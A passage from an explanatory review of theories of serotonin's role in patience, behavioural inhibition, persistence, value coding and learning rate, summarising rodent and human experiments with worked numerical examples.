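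Stimulation did not slow the mice on their way to the food or lengthen nose pokes that had nothing to do with a reward, which suggests that it does not simply make them keep still.

Another possible explanation is that the stimulation feels good, so the mice stay to enjoy it. Fonseca, Murakami and Mainen (2015) tested this in a different strain of mice. They also found that stimulation made the mice wait longer, and then checked whether the mice preferred places where they received it. Doya and colleagues report that the mice showed no preference for these places, either during the stimulation or afterwards. The mice also showed no sign of finding the stimulation unpleasant, which is hard to reconcile with opponency, because a mouse should avoid a place where it repeatedly receives a strong punishment signal.

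Two findings count against a third explanation, that serotonin slows the animal's sense of time so that ten seconds feel like eight. A slower internal clock should have lengthened the wait whenever the stimulation came, but in the 2014 experiment stimulation early in the wait had no effect. It worked best around the time when the mouse was deciding whether to leave. *The Role of the Serotonergic System in Time Perception* reports that, in people, most of the studies of immediate timing that found a significant effect suggest that more serotonin speeds up the internal clock. A faster clock should make an animal leave earlier.

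### Probability and timing

The 2018 experiments varied the chance of a pellet, the number of pellets and the delay. When one pellet came after 3 seconds on 75 percent of trials, activating serotonin neurons lengthened the average wait from 6.95 to 7.89 seconds, and all six mice waited longer. Mice without the light-sensitive protein waited the same time under either colour of light. When the chance of a pellet fell to 25 percent, activation made no difference (5.69 seconds without it and 5.67 with). Offering three pellets at 25 percent made the mice wait longer overall, but activation still had no effect.

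The result at 50 percent is less certain. The waits were 0.15 seconds longer with one pellet and 0.25 seconds longer with three, but neither difference was statistically significant. Only three mice took these tests, so a small effect could easily have gone undetected. The experimenters also knew which trials were which, but this probably mattered little because a computer controlled the light and a beam across the hole timed each wait.

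In a second set of tests, the chance of a pellet stayed at 75 percent and only the timing changed:

| Pellet arrives after | Wait without activation | Wait with activation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 11.00 s | 12.23 s | 12% |
| 4, 6 or 8 seconds | 12.26 s | 14.48 s | 19% |
| 2, 6 or 10 seconds | 13.51 s | 18.05 s | 34% |
| 10 seconds | 17.55 s | 19.40 s | 11% |

The average delay was the same in the first three conditions, so the difference between them came from how hard it was to predict when the pellet would come. The 10-second delays cannot explain the result, because the mice that always had to wait 10 seconds showed only a small increase.

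A change in the discount factor does not easily produce this pattern. Suppose that serotonin raises γ from 0.85 to 0.95, with each second counting as one step. At the start of the wait, a 75 percent chance of one pellet after 3 seconds is worth 0.75 × 0.85³ = 0.46 before the rise and 0.64 after it. A 25 percent chance of three pellets after the same delay is worth the same amounts. If only discounting had changed, the mice should have become more patient in both cases, but they waited 13 percent longer in the first case and did not wait longer in the second.

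The results at different delays are also hard to explain by a rise in γ. The same rise multiplies the value of a pellet 3 seconds away by 1.4 and that of one 10 seconds away by 3.0, yet activation lengthened the wait by about the same percentage at both delays. Uncertain timing should, if anything, have reduced the effect, because the rise in γ multiplies the value of a pellet that always comes at 6 seconds by 1.9, but the average value of pellets at 2, 6 or 10 seconds by only 1.7.

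These calculations use the value at the start of the wait. A mouse that reconsiders during the wait might still be discounting a pellet it expects at 10 seconds, so a more elaborate discounting model could explain some of the timing effect. That model would still predict longer waits at 25 percent.

### Serotonin as confidence in reward

Miyazaki and colleagues propose that serotonin changes what the mouse believes about the trial. In their model, the mouse does not know whether a pellet is coming. It starts with a prior probability p that this is a rewarded trial, and as time passes without a pellet, it revises that probability downwards using Bayes' rule:

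P(reward | t) = p × S(t) / [ p × S(t) + (1 − p) ]

If a pellet is coming, S(t) is the chance that it has not arrived by time t. The mouse decides ten times a second whether to stay or leave, and the lower its estimate of the chance that a pellet is coming, the more likely it is to leave. Serotonin raises p.

Suppose the mouse expects pellets at about 3 seconds, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. By 7 seconds, S(t) has fallen to 0.023. If p is 0.75, the mouse estimates about a 6 percent chance that a pellet is still coming. With the settings that Miyazaki and colleagues used, it then has a 4 percent chance of leaving at each decision, so it will probably leave within two seconds. If serotonin has raised p to 0.95, the estimate is still 30 percent, and the chance of leaving at each decision is less than one in a million.

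The model also explains why unpredictable timing matters more than a long delay. In the example, raising p from 0.75 to 0.95 makes the estimate reach 6 percent about 0.7 standard deviations later. That is 1.4 seconds if the standard deviation is 2 seconds, and 2.8 seconds if it is 4. The average delay has no effect on this shift, except that animals may time long delays less precisely.

The model explains the probability results less convincingly than the timing results. To reproduce the probability results, Miyazaki and colleagues assumed that serotonin raises p more when p is already high. Their formula raises 75 percent to 89, but 25 percent only to 30. So the small effect at low probabilities is largely an assumption of the model, and they acknowledge that this and several other choices were arbitrary. For the timing results, the same increase in p produces a larger shift without any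 special assumption.

If the model is right, serotonin makes the mice in these experiments wait longer by raising their expectation of food. The researchers measured this waiting on trials with no pellet, where each extra second was wasted. The model also contains no punishment. The worst outcome for the mouse is getting nothing, so the experiments don't show whether serotonin would also raise its expectation of a shock. This matters for harm aversion because an animal that overestimated only its chances of reward could be more willing to stay somewhere dangerous.

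### Different effects in different brain regions

Doya's original proposal treated the discount factor as a single setting that serotonin broadcasts across the brain. Miyazaki, Miyazaki and colleagues (2020), in *Serotonergic projections to the orbitofrontal and medial prefrontal cortices differentially modulate waiting*, tested whether the effect depends on where the serotonin goes. They put optical fibres above the ends of serotonin neurons in one of three regions and repeated the waiting task, with five mice for each region. The orbitofrontal cortex helps animals predict the outcomes of their choices, the medial prefrontal cortex helps them time intervals, and the nucleus accumbens is the area where serotonin limits learning from reward. Each mouse also had a fibre in the dorsal raphe nucleus for comparison. The table gives the increase in waiting time, with the raphe figures taken from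 the mice in the orbitofrontal group:

| Region stimulated | 6 s | 4, 6 or 8 s | 2, 6 or 10 s | 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsal raphe nucleus | 13% | 20% | 35% | 12% |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | 12% | 14% | 21% | 11% |
| Medial prefrontal cortex | 1% | 7% | 12% | 1% |
| Nucleus accumbens | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The light did raise serotonin in the nucleus accumbens, so the lack of effect there was not a failure of the method. Light in the medial prefrontal cortex did not raise serotonin in the orbitofrontal cortex, so the difference between those two regions is probably real.

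Changing p by a different amount in each region was not enough to fit these results. Any increase in p large enough to match the results for the medial prefrontal cortex when timing was uncertain was too large for the fixed delays. Miyazaki and colleagues therefore gave the two cortical regions separate estimates of whether a pellet was coming, and weighted the orbitofrontal estimate at 80 percent. The medial prefrontal estimate covers a narrow window of time when the delay is fixed and a wide one when it varies. This is plausible for a region that specialises in timing, but the researchers chose the widths to match the waiting times, so recordings from both regions would be needed to confirm them.

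The nucleus accumbens does seem to matter for a different kind of patience. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, which Miyazaki and colleagues compare with their own, mice chose between a small immediate reward and a larger delayed one. Inhibiting serotonin neurons as the mice decided made them choose the immediate reward more often, and activating the neurons made them choose it less often. Manipulating only these neurons' fibres in the nucleus accumbens had the same effects. This task is closer to the choice between 1 unit now and 3 units later, so Doya's proposal may describe choosing a delayed reward better than continuing to wait for one.

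Miyazaki and colleagues suggest another possibility, that using light to release serotonin might have two effects on waiting that cancel out, because the serotonin reaches two types of receptor in the nucleus accumbens. Blocking one type makes rodents respond too early, while blocking the other makes them do so less often.

### Waiting and working

The definition of patience covers working for a delayed reward as well as waiting for one, and a higher discount factor should encourage both. *The differential effect of optogenetic serotonergic manipulation on sustained motor actions* (Taira, Miyazaki and colleagues, 2024) compared the two. In one task, mice had to keep their noses in a hole for 2, 6 or 10 seconds to get a pellet. In the other, they had to press a lever 8, 16, 32 or 64 times. Some trials in both tasks gave no reward, and the mice could not tell in advance which ones.

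Activating serotonin neurons lengthened waiting in all eight mice, as in the earlier experiments. It did not significantly change how many times they pressed the lever or how long they kept pressing. In a more detailed statistical analysis of only the period before a mouse first checked for food, the mice made slightly fewer and slower presses. Inhibiting the neurons shortened waiting but did not affect the number of presses. It also made mice abandon a lever trial sooner once they had stopped pressing, which again suggests an effect on time spent waiting, not on work.

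Taira and colleagues conclude that the discount factor cannot fully explain these results. The confidence model is also hard to reconcile with them. The lever delivered a pellet on 80 percent of trials, after an unpredictable number of presses. Serotonin had lengthened waiting the most under these conditions, and a mouse that was more confident of a pellet should have kept pressing. Behavioural inhibition, the idea that serotonin holds back action, explains the slight slowing but not why inhibiting the neurons did not increase pressing.

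The two tasks also differed in ways other than the need to act. Without stimulation, mice pressed the lever for 49 seconds on unrewarded trials but waited for only 15 seconds, perhaps because pressing was rewarding in itself or distracted them from the delay. Their training may also have accustomed them to longer delays in the lever task, since 64 presses took much longer than the longest wait. Any of these differences could have hidden an effect of serotonin on persistence.

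Taira and colleagues describe an older experiment in rats that also separated time from effort. Reducing serotonin made the rats less willing to wait for a larger reward, but no less willing to climb a higher barrier to reach one. But Lottem and colleagues found that activating serotonin neurons made foraging mice work longer for water. They stimulated the neurons 25 times a second, whereas the method in the lever experiment makes them fire about 6 times a second. Taira and colleagues suspect that the stronger stimulation also released dopamine, which could have made the mice persist longer by making foraging more rewarding.

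## Does serotonin hold back action when harm is expected?

Serotonin might lengthen waiting but not lever pressing because it promotes behavioural inhibition, and waiting means holding back. Several theorists think serotonin inhibits action when the animal expects punishment. That would be a different kind of harm aversion from learning by punishment, because the animal could stay out of danger without working out which action is best.

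### From punished rats to a theory of threat

In *Reconciling the role of central serotonin neurons in human and animal behavior* (1986), the pharmacologist Philippe Soubrié linked serotonin neurons to the suppression of behaviour, especially in anxiety. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* explains that the idea rested on drug experiments in which researchers blocked serotonin and animals resumed actions that brought punishment. Soubrié inferred that serotonin biases animals towards passive responses.

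Bill Deakin, who had already proposed that serotonin makes animals avoid threats, published a more specific theory with Frederico Graeff in 1991. They argued that the right defence depends on how close the danger is. A rat that smells a cat somewhere nearby should stop foraging and keep still, but a cornered rat has to fight or run. According to the theory, as Faulkner and Deakin summarise it in *The role of serotonin in reward, punishment and behavioural inhibition in humans*, serotonin helps an animal cope with threats it anticipates. It helps the animal learn to avoid them and suppresses the panic that would be appropriate if it were under attack.

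Psychologists measure this sort of inhibition with conditioned suppression. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and separately learns that a light predicts a shock. If the light comes on while the rat is pressing, the rat presses less. This response counts as Pavlovian because the rat loses food by pressing less and doesn't affect the shock.

### Separating punishment from inhibition

The theory of opponency placed dopamine and serotonin at opposite ends of a single axis from reward to punishment. Boureau and Dayan (2010), in *Opponency Revisited*, argue that the theory needs a second axis, from vigorous action to inhibition. They think evolution has tied the two axes together because an animal usually has to go and get food, but can often avoid a distant danger by staying where it is. An animal born with a bias to act for reward and hold back from danger does not have to learn it through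 repeated injuries.

The bias is wrong in two of the four possible cases:

| | Acting is right | Holding back is right |
|---|---|---|
| To gain a reward | Walking to food (easy to learn) | Keeping still until food arrives (hard) |
| To avoid a punishment | Pressing a lever to cancel a shock (hard) | Staying away from a predator (easy to learn) |

The lever that cancels a shock is the important case for harm aversion, because a rat that only froze would never press it. Boureau and Dayan propose that an animal judges outcomes against what it expects. Suppose a tone makes the rat expect a shock worth −1. If it presses the lever and no shock comes, the outcome is worth 0 and the prediction error is 0 − (−1) = +1. Safety therefore works as a reward, and dopamine can reinforce the press. Reinforcing the press is also more efficient than learning to suppress every action that fails to stop the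 shock, since there may be dozens of those and only one that works.

Drug experiments in rats support this division of labour. Rats on dopamine-blocking drugs failed to learn an escape response, but slowly began to make it when researchers later tested them without the drug or shocks. They had apparently learned that the cue was dangerous but needed dopamine to act on that knowledge. Lowering serotonin seems to help animals learn active avoidance, and raising it seems to impair this learning. These effects would be expected if serotonin inhibits action, but should be reversed if it helps animals learn about punishment. Boureau and Dayan caution that these treatments change the overall level of serotonin and may not capture its brief signals.

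They regard inhibition as the simplest of serotonin's roles and leave its role in signalling punishment open. Inhibition does not always involve a threat, however, since serotonin also helps an animal stop eating when it is full. A learning agent that had only this inhibition would be unsafe wherever avoiding harm requires action.

### Cutting off thoughts that look bad

In *Serotonin, Inhibition, and Negative Mood*, Dayan and Huys (2008) built a computational model of the idea that serotonin holds back action, to resolve a contradiction about depression. If serotonin predicts bad outcomes, having less of it should make people feel better. But tryptophan depletion can bring back symptoms in people who have recovered from depression, and SSRIs are a standard treatment for it.

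The model represents a train of thought, in which one thought leads to another until the person reaches an outcome that feels good or bad. There are 800 intermediate thoughts and 200 outcomes, each split evenly between a good side and a bad side. Every intermediate thought has eight links. For a thought on the bad side, three lead to other bad-side thoughts, three to bad outcomes, and one each to a thought and an outcome on the good side. The good side mirrors this, so the model contains about as much good as bad.

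Serotonin can cut the train short. If V is the estimated value of the current thought, the chance of continuing is:

P(continue) = 1 if V is zero or positive

P(continue) = e^(αV) if V is negative

Dayan and Huys set α (alpha), the strength of serotonin's effect, to 20. A thought with a value of −0.1 then has a 14 percent chance of continuing, and one with a value of −0.3 has about a 0.2 percent chance. When a train of thought stops, a new one starts from a random thought.

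The person learns the values by temporal-difference learning, starting with every value at 0. If a thought always leads to an outcome of −0.8, following it to the end three times lowers its estimated value to about −0.1 at the model's learning rate of 0.05. The brake then stops the train of thought 86 percent of the time, and in the main version of the model the person learns nothing when it stops. The estimate therefore stays close to −0.1 for a long time, although the true value is much worse.

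After 20,000 trains of thought, the estimates for good thoughts were accurate, but those for bad thoughts were too optimistic. The person was still better off, spending 55 percent of their time on the good side and getting a positive average outcome in a world that was close to neutral.

### When the brake fails

To imitate tryptophan depletion, Dayan and Huys then lowered α without letting the person learn anything new. The person now follows the thought valued at −0.1 to the outcome of −0.8, which produces a prediction error of −0.7. Someone who had never had the brake would have learned the true value and would have no such error.

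Across the whole simulation, too, setting α to 0 lowered the average outcome to slightly below zero and made surprises at bad outcomes much larger. Surprises at good outcomes hardly changed. The person now spent equal time on the two sides, so they saw their world more accurately and felt worse. Dayan and Huys suggest that people may experience the bad surprises as punishments they cannot control, which other research links to depression.

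This model resolves the contradiction because serotonin both responds to predictions of bad outcomes and keeps the person away from them. But this inhibition also prevents the person from learning how bad the avoided outcomes are. An artificial agent with a built-in avoidance response could have the same problem if it trained with the response and later had to act without it.

Dayan and Huys also let the person favour links to thoughts with higher values. When this preference was very strong, inhibition made the average outcome worse, because every bad-side thought had a link back to the good side and stopping the train of thought removed the chance to take it.

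### Rewards hidden behind losses

Cutting off a line of thought in this way is called pruning, because planners often picture their options as a branching tree. Suppose one path loses 70 points and then gains 140, for a total of +70, while another gains 20 and then loses 20, for a total of 0. A planner who examines both paths to the end takes the first, but one who stops at the first large loss never sees the 140-point gain and takes the second.

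Pruning saves effort in return. With two options at each step, a plan of eight moves has 256 possible sequences, and ruling out one option for the first move removes half of them. Pruning may also leave the total unchanged. If the loss were 140 instead of 70, both paths would total 0.

Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, used this difference to test whether people prune by reflex. Forty-six healthy volunteers learned to move between six boxes on a screen. Two buttons led from each box to two others, and each move either gained 140 or 20 points or lost 20 points or a larger amount. The larger loss was 140, 100 or 70 points, depending on the volunteer's group. On each trial the volunteers started from a random box and made between two and eight moves, trying to earn as many points as possible. On half the trials they had to enter several moves before seeing any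 results.

The researchers compared mathematical models of the volunteers' choices. A model in which people looked ahead to the end of every sequence predicted 77 percent of the choices. The best model predicted 91 percent. In that model, people could stop looking ahead at any step, with a separate probability of stopping after a large loss, and were drawn to boxes that had paid well in the past. Forty of the 46 volunteers were more likely to stop after a large loss than at other points.

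If the planner stops after the loss with probability q, the first path in the example seems to be worth −70 + (1 − q) × 140. Later experiments with this task found that q is about 0.6. At that value the first path seems to be worth −14, so the planner prefers the path worth 0. The planner chooses correctly only if q is below 0.5.

Volunteers pruned about as much when pruning lost them points as when it didn't. This is the main reason to call pruning Pavlovian, since a deliberate strategy should have weakened as it lost them more points. Volunteers could overcome the reflex when the plan was short, and some accepted an early loss to reach the 140 points.

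Simple dislike of losses does not explain the results. The volunteers gave a large loss about 1.4 times the weight of an equal gain, but the model still needed pruning after allowing for this. *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* (Faulkner, Huys and colleagues, 2022) repeated the task with 61 people. In the paper's best model, the large gain had about three times the weight of the large loss, and people still pruned.

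The evidence that serotonin causes pruning is much weaker. Huys and colleagues did not measure or change anyone's serotonin. They relied on the earlier theory and on a correlation, in which volunteers with more symptoms of mild low mood pruned more. They took such symptoms as a possible sign of vulnerability to depression. According to the theory, vulnerable people depend heavily on the brake, which fails during an episode of depression, so depressed people should prune less than healthy ones.

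Faulkner and colleagues tested this prediction with 30 unmedicated depressed people and 31 healthy people. Both groups pruned equally, and pruning was unrelated to the severity of depression. The patients had mild or moderate symptoms, and the researchers did not measure their serotonin, so the theory could still be right about more severe cases. But Nord, Lawson and colleagues (2018), in *Depression is associated with enhanced aversive Pavlovian control over instrumental behaviour*, found a difference in the opposite direction from the prediction. Threatening cues had more control over the actions of depressed people than over those of healthy people. Ten years after the first pruning experiment, Faulkner and colleagues still recommended trying the task after tryptophan depletion.

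### Lowering serotonin in people

Crockett, Clark and Robbins (2009) used tryptophan depletion to study simpler actions. They separately measured how well people withheld a response, how much they slowed down when punishment was possible, and whether they took punishment into account when deciding whether to respond. After a placebo drink, volunteers responded more slowly when they could be punished than when they could be rewarded. Depletion abolished this slowing, and the effect was largest in the people whose blood tryptophan fell furthest. Depletion did not affect how well volunteers withheld responses overall, and they still adjusted their choices to avoid punishment.

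The depleted volunteers lost only the inhibition that expected punishment normally causes, which is a problem for both of the simpler theories. If serotonin were a general brake, they should have found it harder to withhold a response, and if it were a punishment signal, they should have become worse at taking punishment into account.

A follow-up experiment tested whether this inhibition is Pavlovian. Volunteers slowed down when they saw a stimulus that predicted punishment, whichever response they had to make. Serotonin depletion removed the slowing for all responses. If the volunteers had learned that one particular action was dangerous, they would have slowed only for that action, so the stimulus itself must have caused the slowing.

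Another depletion experiment, published in 2013, adapted conditioned suppression for people. Volunteers performed learned actions while they saw cues that predicted something good or bad. Normally, they responded less when they saw the bad cues and more when they saw the good ones. Depletion weakened the effect of the bad cues but did not change the effect of the good ones.

*Tryptophan depletion disinhibits punishment but not reward prediction* found a similar contrast in 41 women, 21 of whom had a drink without tryptophan. The women had to predict rewards and punishments they could not influence. Dayan and Huys describe an earlier experiment with a similar design, in which people failed to press the correct button more often when a punishment would follow. The punishment came whatever they pressed, so hesitating could not help them. This hesitation disappeared after tryptophan depletion.

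These results have not been consistent. In *Studying the effects of dietary body weight-adjusted acute tryptophan depletion* (2015), Gaber, Dingerkus and colleagues, including Crockett, looked for the slowing effect with a different depletion drink and did not find it. Faulkner and colleagues cite an experiment by Hebart and Gläscher in which depletion strengthened the influence of aversive cues on people's actions, the reverse of the 2013 result.

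The pooled experiments give some support to the theory. *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans* found no reliable effect of serotonin on punishment processing as a whole. But in six studies that tested the same people with and without a change in serotonin, more serotonin strengthened aversive Pavlovian responses by about a third of a standard deviation. Such studies are more sensitive because they remove the differences between individuals. Six studies is still a small number, though, and the effect did not appear when the reviewers combined some of them with studies that compared different people.

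Depletion may also affect flexibility more than inhibition. *Serotonin depletion impairs both Pavlovian and instrumental reversal learning in healthy humans* reports two experiments with 97 people in total. Depleted volunteers had trouble updating what they had learned about which action to take and which cue to fear. Someone who is slow to recognise a new threat will also be slow to hold back from it. Trouble with updating cannot easily explain the 2009 result, because the depleted volunteers in that experiment still adjusted their choices to the risk of punishment.

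### Mice that work longer

If serotonin generally suppresses action, activating serotonin neurons should make an animal do less. Most of the waiting experiments could not test this, because the mouse had to keep still to get its food. *Activation of serotonin neurons promotes active persistence in a probabilistic foraging task* (Lottem, Banerjee and colleagues, 2018) used a task in which the mouse had to keep working.

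Thirsty mice moved between two water ports at opposite ends of a box half a metre long. Each time a mouse poked its nose into a port, it might get a drop of water, but the chance fell with every poke. The mouse had to decide when to leave for the other port, about three seconds away. The chance of water at the start of a visit also varied, with no signal, so the mouse had to judge it from the water it received.

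Light activated the serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus on a random half of visits, from the first poke until the mouse left. The ten mice with light-sensitive neurons poked 14.73 times per visit with light and 13.61 times without it. Six control mice without light-sensitive neurons did not poke more when the light was on. The experimenters did not know which mice were controls. The increase was only about one poke, or 8 percent, but if serotonin held back action in general, the mice should have poked less.

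Activation also made the mice poke slightly more vigorously and stay at the port a little longer after the last poke. It did not slow their trip to the other port, even when the researchers turned on the light during the trip.

Lottem and colleagues explain the results with a model in which the mouse might leave after any unrewarded poke. The chance of leaving rises with each failure and drops back when the mouse gets water. Activating serotonin neurons multiplies this chance by a number below 1. For example, if the chance of leaving were a constant 10 percent after each poke, the mouse would make ten pokes on average. If serotonin cut the chance to 9 percent, the mouse would make about eleven.

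### Inhibition or persistence?

These results count strongly against Soubrié's broad theory, but they don't rule out Dayan and Huys's narrower one. In their model, serotonin interrupts a train of thought only when its value is negative, and the foraging task contained no punishment. Lottem and colleagues acknowledge this, pointing out that the depletion effects in people occurred only in aversive situations. The narrower theory still cannot explain why the mice poked *more*, because it predicts no effect without a threat.

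Lottem and colleagues propose that serotonin promotes persistence by making an animal less likely to switch from what it is doing. This would explain why activation prolongs both waiting and poking but does not change the travel time between ports, since a mouse on its way to the other port has already switched.

Persistence does not explain why activation left lever pressing unchanged in the experiment by Taira and colleagues, unless dopamine caused the extra poking, as they suspect. If serotonin makes animals persist, blocking it should also make them give up sooner, but part of Soubrié's original evidence was that animals with blocked serotonin *keep* responding to signals that no longer bring a reward. *Activity patterns of serotonin neurons underlying cognitive flexibility* also describes stopping such useless responses as an important function of serotonin.

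Lottem and colleagues consider a third possibility, that serotonin makes an animal less certain how much reward its surroundings offer. A mouse that is unsure whether the port has stopped giving water has a reason to keep testing it. They favour this explanation over the idea that serotonin changes the benefits or drawbacks of staying, because serotonin neurons respond to both good and bad surprises and mice seem to find the stimulation neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

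They also suggest adding occasional punishments to the foraging task, which could distinguish a response to threat from persistence. If serotonin holds back action when an animal expects harm, activating the neurons should make the mouse poke less at a port that sometimes hurts it. If serotonin promotes persistence in whatever the animal is doing, the mouse should stay longer and receive more punishments.

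## Do newer theories of serotonin replace the older ones?

The opponency, patience and behavioural inhibition theories each explain some experiments and conflict with others. Two newer theories came from recordings of serotonin neurons in mice working for water. According to the prospective code for value, which Harkin and colleagues published in 2025, the neurons respond to how much reward the animal expects and how fast that expectation is changing. According to the other theory, they track how unpredictable rewards are, and so control how quickly the animal learns.

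### A value signal that adapts

Harkin (2023), in the doctoral thesis *Making Sense of Serotonin Through Spike Frequency Adaptation*, set out an earlier version of the prospective code. In this theory, the neurons receive the value of the present state, but they do not pass it on unchanged. When the input to a serotonin neuron suddenly rises, the neuron fires fast at first and then slows down, even if the input stays high. This is called adaptation. It happens because each spike makes the next one harder to trigger for a while, and because serotonin neurons inhibit one another. The firing rate is:

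firing = (1 + A) × v − A × u

Here v is the value input plus background drive, u is a running average of the neuron's recent firing, and A is the strength of adaptation. If the formula gives a negative number, the neuron does not fire. When the input is steady, u catches up with the firing rate, which settles at v. After the input changes suddenly, u lags behind and the firing rate overshoots.

Suppose A is 1, the background drive is 2, and u moves a quarter of the way towards the current firing rate at each step. A cue for water raises the input to 4, and a cue for an air puff lowers it to 1:

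| Moment | Input (water) | Firing (water) | Input (air puff) | Firing (air puff) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cue | 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Cue | 4 | 6.0 | 1 | 0.0 |
| One step after the cue | 4 | 5.0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two steps after the cue | 4 | 4.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Water finished, or puff over | 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| One step after that | 2 | 1.1 | 2 | 2.4 |

The water cue sets off a burst because u is still 2 when the input jumps (2 × 4 − 2 = 6). By the time the puff ends, u has fallen to about 1.1, so the return to normal produces a smaller burst (2 × 2 − 1.1 = 2.9). In a real trial, value also climbs as the water gets closer, but the bursts arise in the same way.

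This explains the results that were hardest to reconcile with opponency. In the recordings by Cohen and colleagues, the neurons that responded most to the smell that predicted water also tended to respond most to the air puff. In Harkin's model, both responses depend on A, so a neuron that adapts strongly has a large burst to both the smell and the puff, while one that does not adapt has neither burst. The model also gives the right order for the smells, with the most firing for the one that predicts water and the least for the one that predicts the puff.

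The timing is less certain. In the model, the response to the puff must be relief at its end, but Cohen and colleagues thought it came too soon for that. Harkin cites another study in which serotonin neurons became active at the end of a punishment and not at the beginning. An unpleasant stimulus that lasted several seconds would help settle this, because it would separate the responses to its start and its end.

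Adaptation can also make a value signal resemble a surprise signal. When water arrives without a cue, value jumps at the same moment, and the model responds more than it would to expected water. But it responds slightly less to unexpected punishments than to expected ones. According to Harkin, the neurons recorded in *Activity patterns of serotonin neurons underlying cognitive flexibility* also responded more strongly to rewards when they were unexpected, but not to punishments. An unsigned prediction error should be larger for unexpected outcomes of both kinds.

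If the theory is right, serotonin neurons are poorly suited to warning of danger. Suppose a worse threat lowers the input to 0.5 instead of 1. The neuron falls silent at either cue, because its firing rate cannot go below zero. The threats differ only in what happens afterwards: how soon the neuron starts firing again and how strongly it rebounds (3.2 for the worse threat and 2.9 for the milder one). Daw and colleagues had pointed out the same limit in dopamine neurons and proposed serotonin as the solution.

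### How well the theory fits

Much of this evidence comes from comparing simulated curves with published ones. For a numerical test, Harkin used recordings of 37 serotonin neurons from *Serotonin neurons modulate learning rate through uncertainty* (Grossman, Bari and Cohen, 2022). In that study, thirsty mice smelled an odour that came before water on 20, 50 or 80 percent of trials, and the percentage changed from time to time without warning.

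The evidence from single neurons was modest. In 8 of the 37 neurons, firing was significantly related to how many of the last five trials had brought water, when chance would produce about two. Two of the eight fired less after more rewards, the opposite of the predicted effect. But all seven neurons with a clear burst at the cue fired more when rewards had been frequent.

The theory did better when Harkin averaged across neurons. It explained 75 percent of the variation in average firing over the course of a trial, on trials Harkin had not used to fit it. Value without adaptation did much worse. The closest alternative, a surprise signal with adaptation, explained 64 percent. Averaging removes much of the noise, so the theory would not predict a single neuron this well. Reward history also had a small effect. Going from water on half of recent trials to water on all of them raised firing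 by about 0.1 spikes a second per neuron, from a background of about 2.5.

Harkin expected a small effect because earlier experiments suggested that serotonin neurons update their estimates over hundreds of trials. Such slow updating might also explain why many of the neurons seemed not to respond to the task at all, although it is equally possible that those neurons don't encode value. Harkin acknowledges that the theory has trouble explaining why some neurons in earlier studies responded to cues for punishment or responded more strongly to smaller rewards.

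A study using a different method gives the theory some independent support. *Scientists reveal serotonin's role in reward anticipation and value encoding* (Dolan, 2024) describes the study, in which the brain released serotonin in response to both a reward and cues for it, and released more for rewards the animal preferred.

### A slow signal in single neurons

A follow-up by the same group, *Extracting Value Coding Features from Individual Serotonin Neurons*, examined how the same 37 neurons fired between trials. The researchers fitted a model in which each neuron learns at its own speed. On average, the neurons seemed to combine the rewards from about a hundred trials, or 10 to 20 minutes, but individual neurons ranged from about 30 trials to 300.

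With a timescale of a hundred trials, each outcome moves the estimate by only about 1 percent of the prediction error. The chance of water changed every 45 trials on average, and in that time the estimate would move just over a third of the way to its new level. A signal this slow reflects how good the whole session has been. This is similar to what Daw and colleagues proposed in 2002, that serotonin's slow signal represents average reward.

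Experiments in macaques also connect the dorsal raphe nucleus to how much reward the environment has recently offered. Wittmann and colleagues (2020) found that monkeys were especially likely to repeat a successful choice when rewards had been plentiful, and to abandon an unsuccessful one when rewards had been scarce. Activity in the dorsal raphe nucleus followed the recent average reward, but it was measured with brain scans, which cannot separate serotonin neurons from the many other cells there.

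Thirst makes the slow signal in mice hard to interpret. A mouse gets less thirsty as it drinks over a session, and a slow estimate of value can drift in much the same way. When the researchers modelled each neuron as following value, thirst or neither, they estimated that 48 percent followed value and 42 percent followed thirst, each plus or minus about 20 percentage points.

They also compared the neurons' activity with the mice's behaviour. Mice lick the spout before the water arrives, and lick more when they expect it. This licking mostly followed the rewards of the last few trials, so it changed much faster than the neurons' activity. Thirst explained the slower changes in licking better than value did. If these neurons do carry value, the mice did not seem to use it to decide how much to lick.

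The journal eLife published *Extracting Value Coding Features from Individual Serotonin Neurons* with its reviews and judged the support for its conclusions incomplete. The reviewers pointed out that the neural data came from the gaps between trials and the licking data from the cue period, so the two may not be comparable. One reviewer considered the measure of thirst too simple because it fell by the same amount with every drink. Another suggested that the mice might have licked less because they were tired, or because licking takes effort. The third noted that the small number of neurons made it hard to separate value from thirst. The paper published with these reviews is the original version, so it does not respond to them.

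### Does serotonin speed up learning?

A higher learning rate makes both good and bad outcomes change an estimate more. Suppose a mouse values a water port at 0.4 and gets water worth 1 there. A learning rate of 0.05 raises the estimate to 0.43, and a rate of 0.1 raises it to 0.46. If no water comes, the estimate falls to 0.38 at the lower rate and 0.36 at the higher one. Doya's original scheme had acetylcholine control the learning rate, but some evidence suggests that serotonin does.

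*An effect of serotonergic stimulation on learning rates for rewards* (Iigaya, Fonseca and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed an experiment in which mice chose between two ports. On each trial, one port had a 40 percent chance of receiving water and the other a 10 percent chance, and any water stayed until the mouse collected it. At one of the ports, the mice also received one second of light, which activated serotonin neurons in four of the eight mice. An earlier analysis had found that the light did not affect which port the mice preferred.

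Iigaya and colleagues noticed that the mice's choices depended on how long they had paused since the last trial. After a short pause, they tended to return to a port that had just given a reward and to leave one that had not. After a pause of more than about seven seconds, their choices reflected the rewards of many earlier trials. The light made an outcome count for more in later choices, but only in those that followed a long pause. The length of the pause before the trial with the light made no difference.

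To explain this, the researchers proposed that mice have two systems that learn on every trial. A short-term memory controls choices after a short pause, and a slower-learning system controls them after a long one, perhaps because the memory has faded. In this account, serotonin speeds up learning only in the slower system. Models in which the light was itself a reward, or made the water more rewarding, fitted the mice's choices less well.

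The light may only have corrected a deficit. Without it, the mice with light-sensitive neurons learned more slowly than normal mice, and with it they learned at about the normal rate. Iigaya and colleagues suggest that repeated stimulation or the genetic modification had slowed their learning. So the experiment does not show that extra serotonin would speed up learning in normal mice.

### Learning from unexpected failures

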